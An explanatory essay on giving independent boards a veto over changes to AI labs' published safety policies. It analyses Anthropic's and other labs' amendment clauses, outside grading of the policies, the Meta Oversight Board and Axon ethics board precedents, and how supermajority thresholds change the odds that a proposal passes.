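# Independent safety boards with a veto over changes to an AI lab's safety policy

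## Why it matters who can change a lab's safety policy

An AI lab is a company that develops highly capable AI models. Its safety policy is a published document in which it explains how it assesses catastrophic risks from those models and what it will do to limit them. The first such policy appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The people who run a lab can usually rewrite its policy. An independent safety board with a veto would prevent them from changing it without the consent of a body outside the lab's management.

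### What a safety policy contains

In most policies, the lab's main promise is that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the lab will put certain safeguards in place before it goes further. The level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without new precautions is called a capability threshold. The lab tests whether a model has reached this threshold, typically during training, before release and afterwards. Safeguards include security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and measures against misuse by people who have access to it. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine had capability thresholds, all twelve had safeguards on deployment, and eight set conditions under which the lab would stop developing a model.

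Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) for AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such systems, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving on its "ASL-3 protections", which include automated filters against dangerous uses, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, continual testing for ways around them, and security controls.

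Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in the safety policy and whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, make these decisions. Under OpenAI's equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

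All twelve policies also provide for their own revision in some way. The amendment clause sets out who may propose, review and approve a change. Every other promise in the policy depends on this clause, which is usually short.

### A rule that its author can rewrite

A threshold in a safety policy places little burden on a lab until a model reaches it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that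 by August 18 the company had paused about two weeks of training, its largest planned training run was on hold, and its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needed.

OpenAI announced the same day that it was rewriting the framework. It said the document, mostly from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building, and that may well be right. Nothing in the announcement implies that the new version would be weaker. But the timing illustrates a general problem. A lab tends to learn how burdensome a rule is and what is wrong with it at about the same time, and outsiders cannot easily tell which prompted a rewrite.

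Suppose a model has crossed a threshold and the required safeguards are not ready. The lab can hold the model back, break the rule or change the rule. Breaking the rule is embarrassing and may be unlawful, since California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the risk frameworks they publish. Changing it is usually lawful and need not be very embarrassing if the lab explains the change well. A lab that considers only its own interest will keep the rule as long as keeping it hurts the lab less than the loss of trust from changing it would. The harm from keeping the rule grows with the model's commercial value and the closeness of competitors, but there is no particular reason to expect the loss of trust to grow as much. The lab is therefore most likely to change the rule when a great deal depends on it.

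This is a simplification, because labs do sometimes accept large costs voluntarily. In December 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Conviction and reputation evidently have some influence, but they cannot assure outsiders that a lab will make the same choice the next time safety is costly. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, concluded that labs which want the public to take self-regulation seriously must insulate the people who guard the public interest from the profit motive and the ordinary company hierarchy.

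There is a serious case for leaving labs free to rewrite their safety policies. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development, partly on these grounds. A board member quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* compared such pledges to tying oneself to the mast. The research organisation GovAI judged in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is on balance better than commitments a lab will not follow, though it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

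These are good reasons for a safety policy to be amendable, but they don't settle who should judge when an amendment is needed. A lab that believes its rivals have made a rule pointless could make that case to people with no stake in the answer. But a mistaken veto could hold back a careful lab without benefiting anyone, and a lab that expects vetoes may write vaguer promises from the start.

### The corporate terms

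A company's board of directors has final authority over the company. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves major decisions. Stockholders normally elect the directors, but a company can create a special class of voting stock whose holders have the right to elect particular directors.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and to put the interests of the corporation and its stockholders ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, this tends to make them favour the stockholders' financial interest. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, directors must weigh that purpose alongside the stockholders' interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the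 long-term benefit of humanity." Its directors must weigh this purpose but don't have to put it first, which leaves them a good deal of discretion.

Some labs also give power to people who are not investors. A nonprofit parent controls a company, for example through a right to appoint its directors. It has no owners, and its own board must serve a charitable mission. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit parent of the OpenAI company. In a trust, trustees hold property or powers for a purpose set out in its founding documents. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. Caputo cites the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, who saw both structures as attempts to protect governance from the pressure for profit and to constrain the chief executive, but was sceptical that they would succeed.

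### Degrees of outside constraint

If a lab has no duty to announce changes to its safety policy, it can change the policy without telling anyone. Even concern for its reputation then does little to restrain it, unless someone has kept the old version and compares the two.

Public notice at least exposes the lab to criticism, which can deter a change it would be ashamed to defend, but notice cannot stop a change the lab is willing to defend. Anthropic's policy includes a change log that lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026, and Anthropic (2026) posts marked-up comparisons for several of them. When revisions come every month or two, an important one may go unnoticed among minor ones. Senate Bill 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework, so the lab could act on the new rule before anyone outside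 had read it. The legal duty may also apply to a different document from the lab's safety policy. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal obligations and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents.

Consultation obliges the lab to hear a reviewing body (a board, committee or trust) before it decides. This can catch mistakes and force management to explain its reasons. It also gives the reviewing body time to use its other powers, and management would be unwise to ignore trustees who elect the directors. But the reviewing body does not make the decision, and if its advice is private, the public may never learn that it objected. Anthropic's trust has this role, since the company's board approves policy changes "in consultation with" the trustees.

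If the ordinary board must approve changes to the safety policy, a chief executive under pressure to launch cannot rewrite it alone. This is a check on haste, but a weaker one on changes that would make the company money, because directors may owe their seats to stockholders and have duties towards them. Directors also depend on management for information. Caputo observed in 2024 that OpenAI's board relied for warnings about dangerous models on an internal group whose members the chief executive appointed.

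Requiring approval from an independent body is the first arrangement that can stop a loosening (a change that permits more risk or requires less caution) when management, directors and investors all want it. How much it achieves depends on how independent the body is. Caputo's model is the American independent agency. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed has its own income. If a body's members serve short terms and the company can remove them at will, they have the same formal veto but much less freedom to use it. Even a well-protected body won't stop a loosening it agrees with, and it may agree because it has heard only management's account. Unless the rule treats loosening and tightening differently, the body can block either one just as easily.

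A supermajority requirement raises the share of votes the deciding body needs to change the policy. On a board of nine, a simple majority is five votes, two thirds is six, and 85% is eight, so at 85% any two members can block a change. This guards against a narrow majority that management has appointed or won over. It doesn't stop a change that nearly every member supports, and it lets a small minority keep a bad rule in place. Nor does it replace independence, because management may find it easier to win 85% of a board chosen by stockholders than a bare majority of trustees who own no shares.

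Two gaps remain at every level. Others may hold an override, meaning the power to remove the reviewing body or cancel its authority. A veto over the policy's text also does not cover how the lab interprets it. At Anthropic, for instance, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

### Blocking a release, approving a risk report, blocking a change

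Three powers are easy to confuse, partly because the same committee or trust may hold more than one of them.

The power to block a release applies to one release of one model, and does not by itself give its holder a say over the standard the next model must meet. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety at the OpenAI company, can halt releases. Amodei has proposed giving regulators a similar power that also covers training and internal use.

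A risk report is a lab's account of how dangerous its models are at a given date and whether their benefits justify the risk. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the trust must also approve it in one case, when the decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This gives the trustees real power, but they are approving an assessment made under the existing policy, which can change between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

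Outside review of a risk report is an even weaker check than approval. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could publish its disagreement, but Anthropic remained free to keep its own view. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, based on what it expected from future models. Neither judgement required amending the policy.

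A veto over policy changes protects the standard and so affects every later release and report, but it gives its holder no direct control over them. Suppose a committee can stop any release that breaches the policy, but management can amend the policy. If a model crosses a threshold, management can raise the threshold, and the committee can no longer stop the release. A committee that can halt a release on its own judgement of the danger is in a stronger position, but it must argue each case against a policy that permits the launch. Now suppose a trust can veto amendments but has no other power. Management can leave the threshold unchanged and conclude that the model falls just short of it, and the trustees have no say in that decision.

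## What published safety policies say about changing them

METR counted twelve safety policies that provide for their own revision. It looked for an intention to revise the policy periodically and a protocol for doing so, which a lab can have without giving anyone outside its management a say. Whether a reviewing body could stop a change depends on what triggers a change, who may propose it, who must be told about it, who must agree, and when the public finds out.

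Anthropic's amendment clause is the easiest to analyze because the company has published several versions of it since 2023, with changes in wording. In July 2026, the clause was three sentences long.

### From proposal to publication

The July 2026 clause does not require any particular event to occur before Anthropic changes its policy. The first version, from 2023, was more specific. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, quotes both the old and new wording. In 2023 Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or slightly modifying a set of tests. It could imagine a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and promised to do this only in consultation with governments.

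By October 2024 the trigger was more ordinary. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic would then add only a small risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The commentary's author accepted the idea but didn't think the size of Anthropic's added risk should settle the matter, because a careful lab racing reckless ones might be right to take on a substantial risk if that lowered the total. The author also wanted Anthropic to be much blunter about the danger, for example by estimating the casualties to expect from its models each year.

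The 2026 clause does not specify grounds for changing the policy, so the board is free to respond to events nobody foresaw. But the clause also gives directors or trustees who dislike a proposed change no standard to hold management to, and a reviewing body with a veto would probably want one.

Under the clause, only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes. Read literally, it requires them to do so jointly, so the officer could in principle hold up a change, though an employee is not well placed to resist a chief executive for long. Directors can presumably ask the chief executive for a proposal, but trustees who thought a threshold was too lax would have no formal way to put a stricter one to a vote.

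The board then approves the change "in consultation with the LTBT". The 2023 wording had the board act "following consultation with" the trust, so the consultation had to come first. Neither wording specifies how long the trustees have, what papers they receive or what happens if they object.

The rest of the policy is strong evidence that "in consultation with" in the amendment clause does not mean the trust must consent. Where Anthropic wants the trust's consent, it uses a different term, such as the "explicit approval" it requires for some risk reports. The rule for choosing outside reviewers of risk reports is even stronger evidence. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, the company chose these reviewers in consultation with the board and the trust. In April it amended the policy so that it still consults the board but must obtain the trust's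 approval. Anthropic evidently distinguishes consultation from approval, and it left the amendment clause unchanged.

Anthropic has also loosened its rule on public notice. In October 2024 it undertook to update the public version "before any changes take effect". By February 2026 it had to publish the new version only "prior to or on its effective date". The practical loss is smaller than it seems, because the old rule set no minimum period and an hour's notice would have met it. But Anthropic no longer has to give outsiders any warning. Critics who first see a rule on the day it takes effect can only ask for it to be reversed. Even two weeks' notice would let them put their objections to the trustees while the consultation was still open.

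The last step is the change log. Anthropic's entry for July 2026 lists five changes and explains most of them. For example, the company now guarantees the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance, because it considers some of the contents too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. The entry for version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, is two sentences and a link to a separate explanation. Anthropic has posted marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A marked-up rewrite might be close to unreadable, but without one, readers have to check by hand whether a given promise remained in the policy after the largest revisions. None of the log's entries mentions the new rule on notice.

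A log also depends on the lab's own view of what is important. Version 3.0 called for "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each risk report. By July, Anthropic committed only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which does not clearly require anyone separate from the drafters. In the log, Anthropic listed internal feedback among the changes in version 3.1 and described the revision as mostly clarification. Its website notice for the same version described two other updates and some smaller edits for style and clarity. The change may not have affected how Anthropic reviews its reports, but a reviewing body that votes only on changes the lab considers substantial would probably never have seen it.

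### How the labs compare

The table gives Anthropic's policy as of July 2026 and the versions of the others that METR listed in December 2025. OpenAI has since announced that it is rewriting its framework. The last column shows whether each policy had conditions for halting work when METR compared them. These conditions are among the most expensive for a lab to honor, so they are among the most likely to be amended.

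| Lab and policy | Provision for changes | Conditions for halting, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Development and deployment (in version 2.2) |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Internal Safety Advisory Group recommends | Development and deployment |
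| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Provides for updates | Development and deployment |
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy | Board decides, with outside advice | Development |
| G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework | Governance board proposes; executives approve | Development and deployment |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Provides for updates | Development and deployment |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Provides for updates | Development and deployment |
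| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Provides for updates | Deployment |

METR's count shows that the policies of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI provide for updates, but not who must agree to them.

The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are likely to understand the tests better than any trustee, and they may notice a weakening that an outsider would miss. But they work for the company whose policy they are reviewing, and the company can still make a change they oppose.

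At Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software, the board decides on changes to the safety policy with advice from outside the company. Outside advisers risk less than staff do by objecting. The value of their advice depends on who picks them and whether anyone else learns what they said.

At G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, the governance board proposes changes and the executives approve them, the reverse of Anthropic's order. The final decision therefore belongs to the people whom a veto would normally restrain. The board could still block a loosening by declining to propose it, but only if nobody else may propose changes and the executives cannot replace or instruct the board's members. Even then, the executives could refuse any tightening.

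The amendment clauses in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic and G42 do not give any independent body a veto. Anthropic's and Magic's boards can reject changes that management proposes, but each is the company's own board. Anthropic's board comes closest to being independent because its trustees can elect a majority of the directors who vote, a power that The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported from the company's filing for its stock market listing. But trustees who objected to an amendment would still have to rely on those directors to vote it down.

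### What counts as a change

The value of a veto over changes depends on what counts as a change. Anthropic's clause applies to "changes to the RSP", meaning the document itself. That document defines the company's capability thresholds, so the board must approve any revision to those definitions. Anthropic has revised them often, changing the threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026 and the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May.

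The July revision shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change loosens a policy or clarifies it. Anthropic had to decide whether a model would cross the threshold if AI tools sped up research dramatically while other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level or even declined. It decided that the model would not, because the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. Readers who had always understood the threshold that way would see no change, but readers who had taken it as a measure of how much AI contributes to research would see a higher threshold. Under a rule that treats loosening and tightening differently, someone has to classify such changes, and if management does so, it can decide which changes need consent.

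Anthropic's 2023 policy also required the board to approve in advance the evaluations that would show whether a model had become dangerous. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024. Instead of running tests specified beforehand, its staff would make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. The company said that fixed tests could miss emerging risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for board approval to be practical.

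These are good reasons to let staff change tests without the board's approval. Suppose the board has approved a set of questions about making a pathogen, and staff later find that the answers have leaked into the model's training data. Under the old procedure, staff must wait for the board to approve a replacement, run a test they know is poor, or break the rule. Under the new one, they can replace the test the same day. But they can also replace a test because a model has done alarmingly well on it, and the new test may be less likely to show that the model has crossed the threshold. Because the threshold itself would not change, a board with a veto over the policy's text could not block the replacement. One possible compromise is for the board to approve how strong the evidence must be, while staff choose the tests and report the results of every test they drop.

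Anthropic's 2023 policy included sample tasks for measuring whether a model could work autonomously, and staff later replaced them with others. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic conceded that the old policy could be read as requiring a formal update first. It believed the new tasks were a stronger test of the same ability, which was to complete work that takes an expert two to eight hours. In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one reader concluded that the threshold referred to a whole class of tasks with certain properties, of which the listed tasks were only a sample. On that reading, staff had improved a measurement, but if the list itself was the rule, they had changed the rule without the board's approval. Nothing suggests that the switch did any harm, but the policy did not make clear which reading was correct, and so who had to consent.

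Interpretation has become more important since then. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed required controls, while the current one mostly recommends that a developer make a strong argument for safety. The company acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that a policy built on flexible arguments, which Anthropic can also change at any time, rests on trust, and that readers should treat it as a plan of action. Anthropic does still need its board's approval for changes, but the criticism still largely holds, because a lab that can satisfy a requirement by argument will seldom need to amend it.

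Linked documents have the same problem. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, safeguards and alignment. It shares the roadmap with the board and the trust, but neither has to approve it. The company says it will strive not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it. This is a sensible norm, but nobody outside management is responsible for applying it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the old wording of goals the company has completed or meaningfully modified. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of all the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, judged that it had met it on October 6, and removed it from the roadmap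 on October 19. The archive makes this change easy to follow, but Anthropic could use the same process to drop a goal it had failed to meet.

Anthropic's main policy lists planned safeguards beside each threshold. According to a footnote, this column only summarizes commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in associated documents. The amendment clause does not protect a commitment that is in the roadmap, although a reader of the column could easily assume that only the board can alter it.

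Other supporting documents can also change on their own schedule. Anthropic released a new version of its procedure for staff who report breaches of the policy internally in February 2026 and publicly on March 24. If the public notice rule had applied to this document, the company would have had to publish it by the day it took effect.

Anthropic may change the details of its ASL-3 protections as long as they remain at least as robust and it publishes updates in its risk reports. Staff can therefore improve a filter without asking the board, but weakening the protections overall would break the policy unless the board amended it first. This arrangement would fit well with a veto because the reviewing body would not have to vote on routine engineering. That body would still need a way to check whether a new safeguard is as good as the old one.

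The amendment clause is part of the policy, and Anthropic has given it no special protection. After consulting the trust one last time, the board could remove the duty to consult it by the same vote it uses to correct a definition. The board could remove a veto written into the policy in the same way, unless the clause also required the reviewing body's consent to changes to the clause itself.

### How outside graders score oversight

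*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve labs' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Board oversight falls under risk governance, one of four areas that Stelling and colleagues assessed. The governance criteria also cover decision-making, advice and internal challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. The median lab scored 20% on governance. A policy that matched the best lab on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, a gap of 55 percentage points, the widest in any area. In risk analysis the gap was only 22 points, because even the best practices scored poorly. Stelling and colleagues suggest that labs can borrow governance arrangements from other industries, whereas parts of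 risk analysis for advanced AI may still need inventing. If so, the weak governance scores are harder to excuse, because labs could raise them without waiting for a scientific advance.

The labs scored even lower on independent internal checks. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, with Anthropic at 75% and G42, Microsoft and Cohere at 25% each. Seven of the twelve labs scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto over major steps such as pausing development.

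The governance score combines board oversight with five other subjects, so 20% is not a grade for boards alone. The graders assessed what labs had written, which may differ from what they do, and looked more for the presence of commitments than for their quality. They also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. A good score does not imply an independent veto, because Anthropic scored highest overall even though its board only has to consult its trust.

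Their findings also show that some labs had weakened commitments over time without clear justification. When a lab did not log its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. Every lab also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A reviewing body could compare a proposed amendment with a stated limit, such as a maximum probability of a given level of harm, to see whether the change would allow more risk. Without such a limit, it would first have to work out what the old policy permitted.

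## Who sits on the board and how many votes a change needs

A lab giving an independent body a veto over its safety policy would have to decide who the members are, what ties they may have to the company, and how many must agree before a change goes through. The nearest precedents are outside bodies that technology companies set up for other purposes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about what users may post. Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had an ethics board that advised it on new products.

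### Independence as a set of conditions

A company can call any body independent, so the word is useful only when outsiders can check it against documents. Replacing the word with narrower conditions that a body either meets or fails helps them do that.

Whoever appoints the members can pick people who already agree with management. A board that fills its own vacancies avoids this after the first appointments, but the company usually chooses the founding members, and the board may become a circle of like-minded friends. Once a vote is near, the power to remove members matters more than the power to appoint them. A short renewable term has much the same effect as a removal power, since the appointer can wait a few months and decline to renew it. Caputo noted in 2024 that membership of OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group rotated every year, which left little time to build institutional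 memory. He proposed that the company's board ratify appointments to the group and that its members be protected from removal.

Pay is a smaller problem if the company cannot vary it with the outcome of votes, and smaller still if the money for fees and staff already sits in a fund that the company cannot take back. Shares are worse than fees, because a member with $2 million of a lab's stock gains $200,000 if a launch lifts the price by 10%, and this can affect a vote even if nobody mentions it. A thorough conflict-of-interest rule would also cover stock in the lab's competitors and suppliers, and grants from the lab to a member's employer.

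Safety board members who also sit on the company's board have legal duties to the company, and they may already have approved the plan that a policy change is meant to accommodate. The OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI company have overlapping boards. One advantage of overlap is that directors hear about plans early.

A board without its own staff has to trust much of what management tells it. Suppose a lab sends part-time reviewers a long technical proposal and asks for a decision within two weeks. The reviewers would need staff to read the test results for them and a right to question the engineers who ran the tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out a design for an oversight board for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches humans at all cognitive tasks. The board would have the same access to data centers, information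 and personnel as contractors working on site.

Members also need to understand what they read, which is hard to combine with independence because many of the people who know the most capable models best work for the labs. Academic standing is a poor substitute for this knowledge. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and recommends choosing members specifically for their knowledge of those risks. Independent research organizations such as METR are one place to look for such members.

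### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board hears appeals from users and referrals from Meta about individual posts. Under its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta must carry out the board's decision on a post within seven days unless doing so could break the law. The board can only recommend changes to the underlying policy. Meta must respond publicly to a recommendation within 60 days, but it may refuse.

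The charter of Meta's Oversight Board (2023) provides for 11 to 40 members, who may serve up to three terms of three years each. It bars tying their pay to how they decide cases or removing them for those decisions. Meta chose the first co-chairs and then picked the other founding members with them. Since then, a majority of the board has had to approve each new candidate.

Meta has the most influence over the board through the trust that funds it. Meta selects the trustees, who formally appoint the board's members. The board has its own staff, but Meta may refuse to give it information that Meta decides it does not reasonably need. Such a rule would hamper a safety board at an AI lab, because the document that management least wants to share could be the one that shows why an amendment is dangerous.

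Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's policy recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, which Meta published. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that Meta has implemented 75% of the board's recommendations. That is a good record for a body that cannot compel Meta to follow its advice. But these figures give the same weight to a clearer notice for users, which takes Meta little effort, as to a change of strategy.

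In January 2025 Meta announced an end to its fact-checking program in the United States and relaxed its rules on contentious subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The Oversight Board first responded that it looked forward to working with Meta over the coming weeks to understand the changes in greater detail, which suggests that it had little part in planning them. Three months later, the Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, and asked it to assess their effects on human rights. Meta needed nobody's consent to make the changes. The Board could order it to restore individual posts but had no vote on its content rules.

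Meta consulted the board before expanding Community Notes, its replacement for fact-checking, abroad. Users of the system write and rate notes that add context to posts. Jahangir (2026) reported in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that Meta asked for an opinion in November 2025 and received it the following March. The board set out criteria for excluding countries or delaying a launch, such as armed conflict or an approaching election, but did not tell Meta to halt. In September 2026, after Meta had announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, the Oversight Board (2026) welcomed the decision to test before expanding. It was still waiting for the first report it had requested, on how Meta would decide to move from testing to full use. So the advice had some effect on the pace, but Meta kept control of the timetable.

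The board's weakest point is its income. Meta cannot punish a decision by taking back money it has paid into the trust, because those payments are irrevocable, but it decides whether to pay more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, planned further cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. Its sources blamed budget pressure and shifting priorities, and the report does not tie the cuts to a particular ruling. In May Meta committed another $13 million to carry the board through 2028. Its earlier commitment, made in 2024, was at least $30 million a year for three years, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Quartz (2026) reported that by May the board had received only half of a smaller portion set aside for 2028, because talks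 about its future were unfinished.

In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) rebuked Meta for wrongly restricting political accounts before elections in the United States and Brazil, so its members can evidently criticize the company that funds them. Meta will decide whether they have a staff to help them do so in 2029.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon's board had no binding powers, but its advice influenced the company for some years. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members listed their successes, which included Axon keeping facial recognition out of its products and withdrawing a tool that collected data from social media.

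In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small pilot of a drone armed with a Taser, which would have been used only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. The majority accepted that the weapon could save lives. But they thought it irresponsible to deploy it while some police agencies failed to enforce their own policies, according to *ION Takeaways*, the Policing Project's summary of the resigned members' later report. Because Axon could go ahead anyway, the board also drew up the safeguards it would want in a pilot.

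On June 2, shortly after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to develop Taser drones and station them in schools and other public places, with surveillance cameras to activate them. The board had never evaluated this use. Barry Friedman, its former chair, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. On June 6, nine of the twelve members resigned, and Axon said the same day that it was halting the project (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*).

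The resignations therefore achieved what the vote had not. But the nine members who resigned gave up their influence over Axon's later decisions. The Markup reported in September 2023 that the company had since bought a maker of military drones. In December 2025, according to the Daily Herald, Axon began a pilot of facial recognition on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, although it had set that technology aside in 2019 on the ethics board's advice. Friedman objected again, this time as an outsider. Axon had also set up a new advisory body in 2022, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council gives its views on a limited number of early products each year. Its task is narrower than the old board's, and its role is still only advisory.

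If Axon had needed the board's consent for the pilot, the proposal would have failed, because it received only four of twelve votes. But a veto over that pilot would not have stopped Axon from announcing a different use of the same weapon. Similarly, a veto over a lab's safety policy does not cover commitments recorded in other documents.

### What a supermajority can protect

Most discussion of supermajorities concerns votes to amend the policy. A lab can also require a supermajority to appoint or remove reviewers, and to abolish the reviewing body or cancel its powers. If the requirement covers only amendments, the lab can easily get around it by replacing the reviewers or removing their powers.

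Suppose a seven-member safety board must approve any loosening of the policy by five votes, and three members support a change management wants. If the company's directors can replace board members by a simple majority, they can get the five votes by replacing two opponents with supporters. Removing a member should therefore be at least as hard as changing the policy, and should require a reason such as misconduct.

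The Oversight Board's bylaws show why rules for removing members need careful drafting. The board can remove a member only for a breach of the code of conduct, and only by a two-thirds vote of the other members. The "individual managers" of the company that employs the staff must then approve the removal, with the consent of the individual trustees. The individual trustees automatically serve as the individual managers, so these two approvals come from the same people and are not separate checks. The trustees may also remove a member for a breach on their own initiative, without a board vote.

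Appointments need a more moderate threshold, because if a new member needs six votes out of seven, two members can keep a seat empty indefinitely. The empty seat then counts as a vote against in every other decision if the threshold is a share of all seats. If the threshold is a share of the members present, absences make approval easier. The Oversight Board had 21 members in April 2025. Its ordinary decisions need a majority of those present, and a quorum is a majority of the membership, so eleven members could meet and six of them could decide.

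Abolition is the hardest act to guard against because it can happen without a vote. Amending the charter of Meta's Oversight Board requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the board, so the board can veto its own formal abolition. But Meta can achieve much the same result by not renewing the board's funding. Other people may also be able to override a board, as Anthropic's stockholders can override its trust.

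### How the threshold changes the odds

A simple model can help in choosing how many votes to require. Suppose a board has seven members, and each approves a given proposal with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the proposal needs *m* votes, the probability that it passes is the sum of C(7, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(7 − *k*) over *k* from *m* to 7, where *k* is the number of approvals and C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of seven.

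Suppose management presents a harmful loosening so persuasively that each of the seven members independently approves it with probability 0.6. If six votes are needed, the loosening passes about 16% of the time. The probability of exactly six approvals is 7 × 0.6^6 × 0.4, or about 0.131, and the probability of seven is 0.6^7, or about 0.028. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds, for a good change that each member approves with probability 0.8, and for boards whose members do not all vote independently.

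| How members vote | Proposal | 4 of 7 needed | 5 of 7 needed | 6 of 7 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | Harmful | 71% | 42% | 16% |
| Independently | Good | 97% | 85% | 58% |
| Always alike | Harmful | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always alike | Good | 80% | 80% | 80% |
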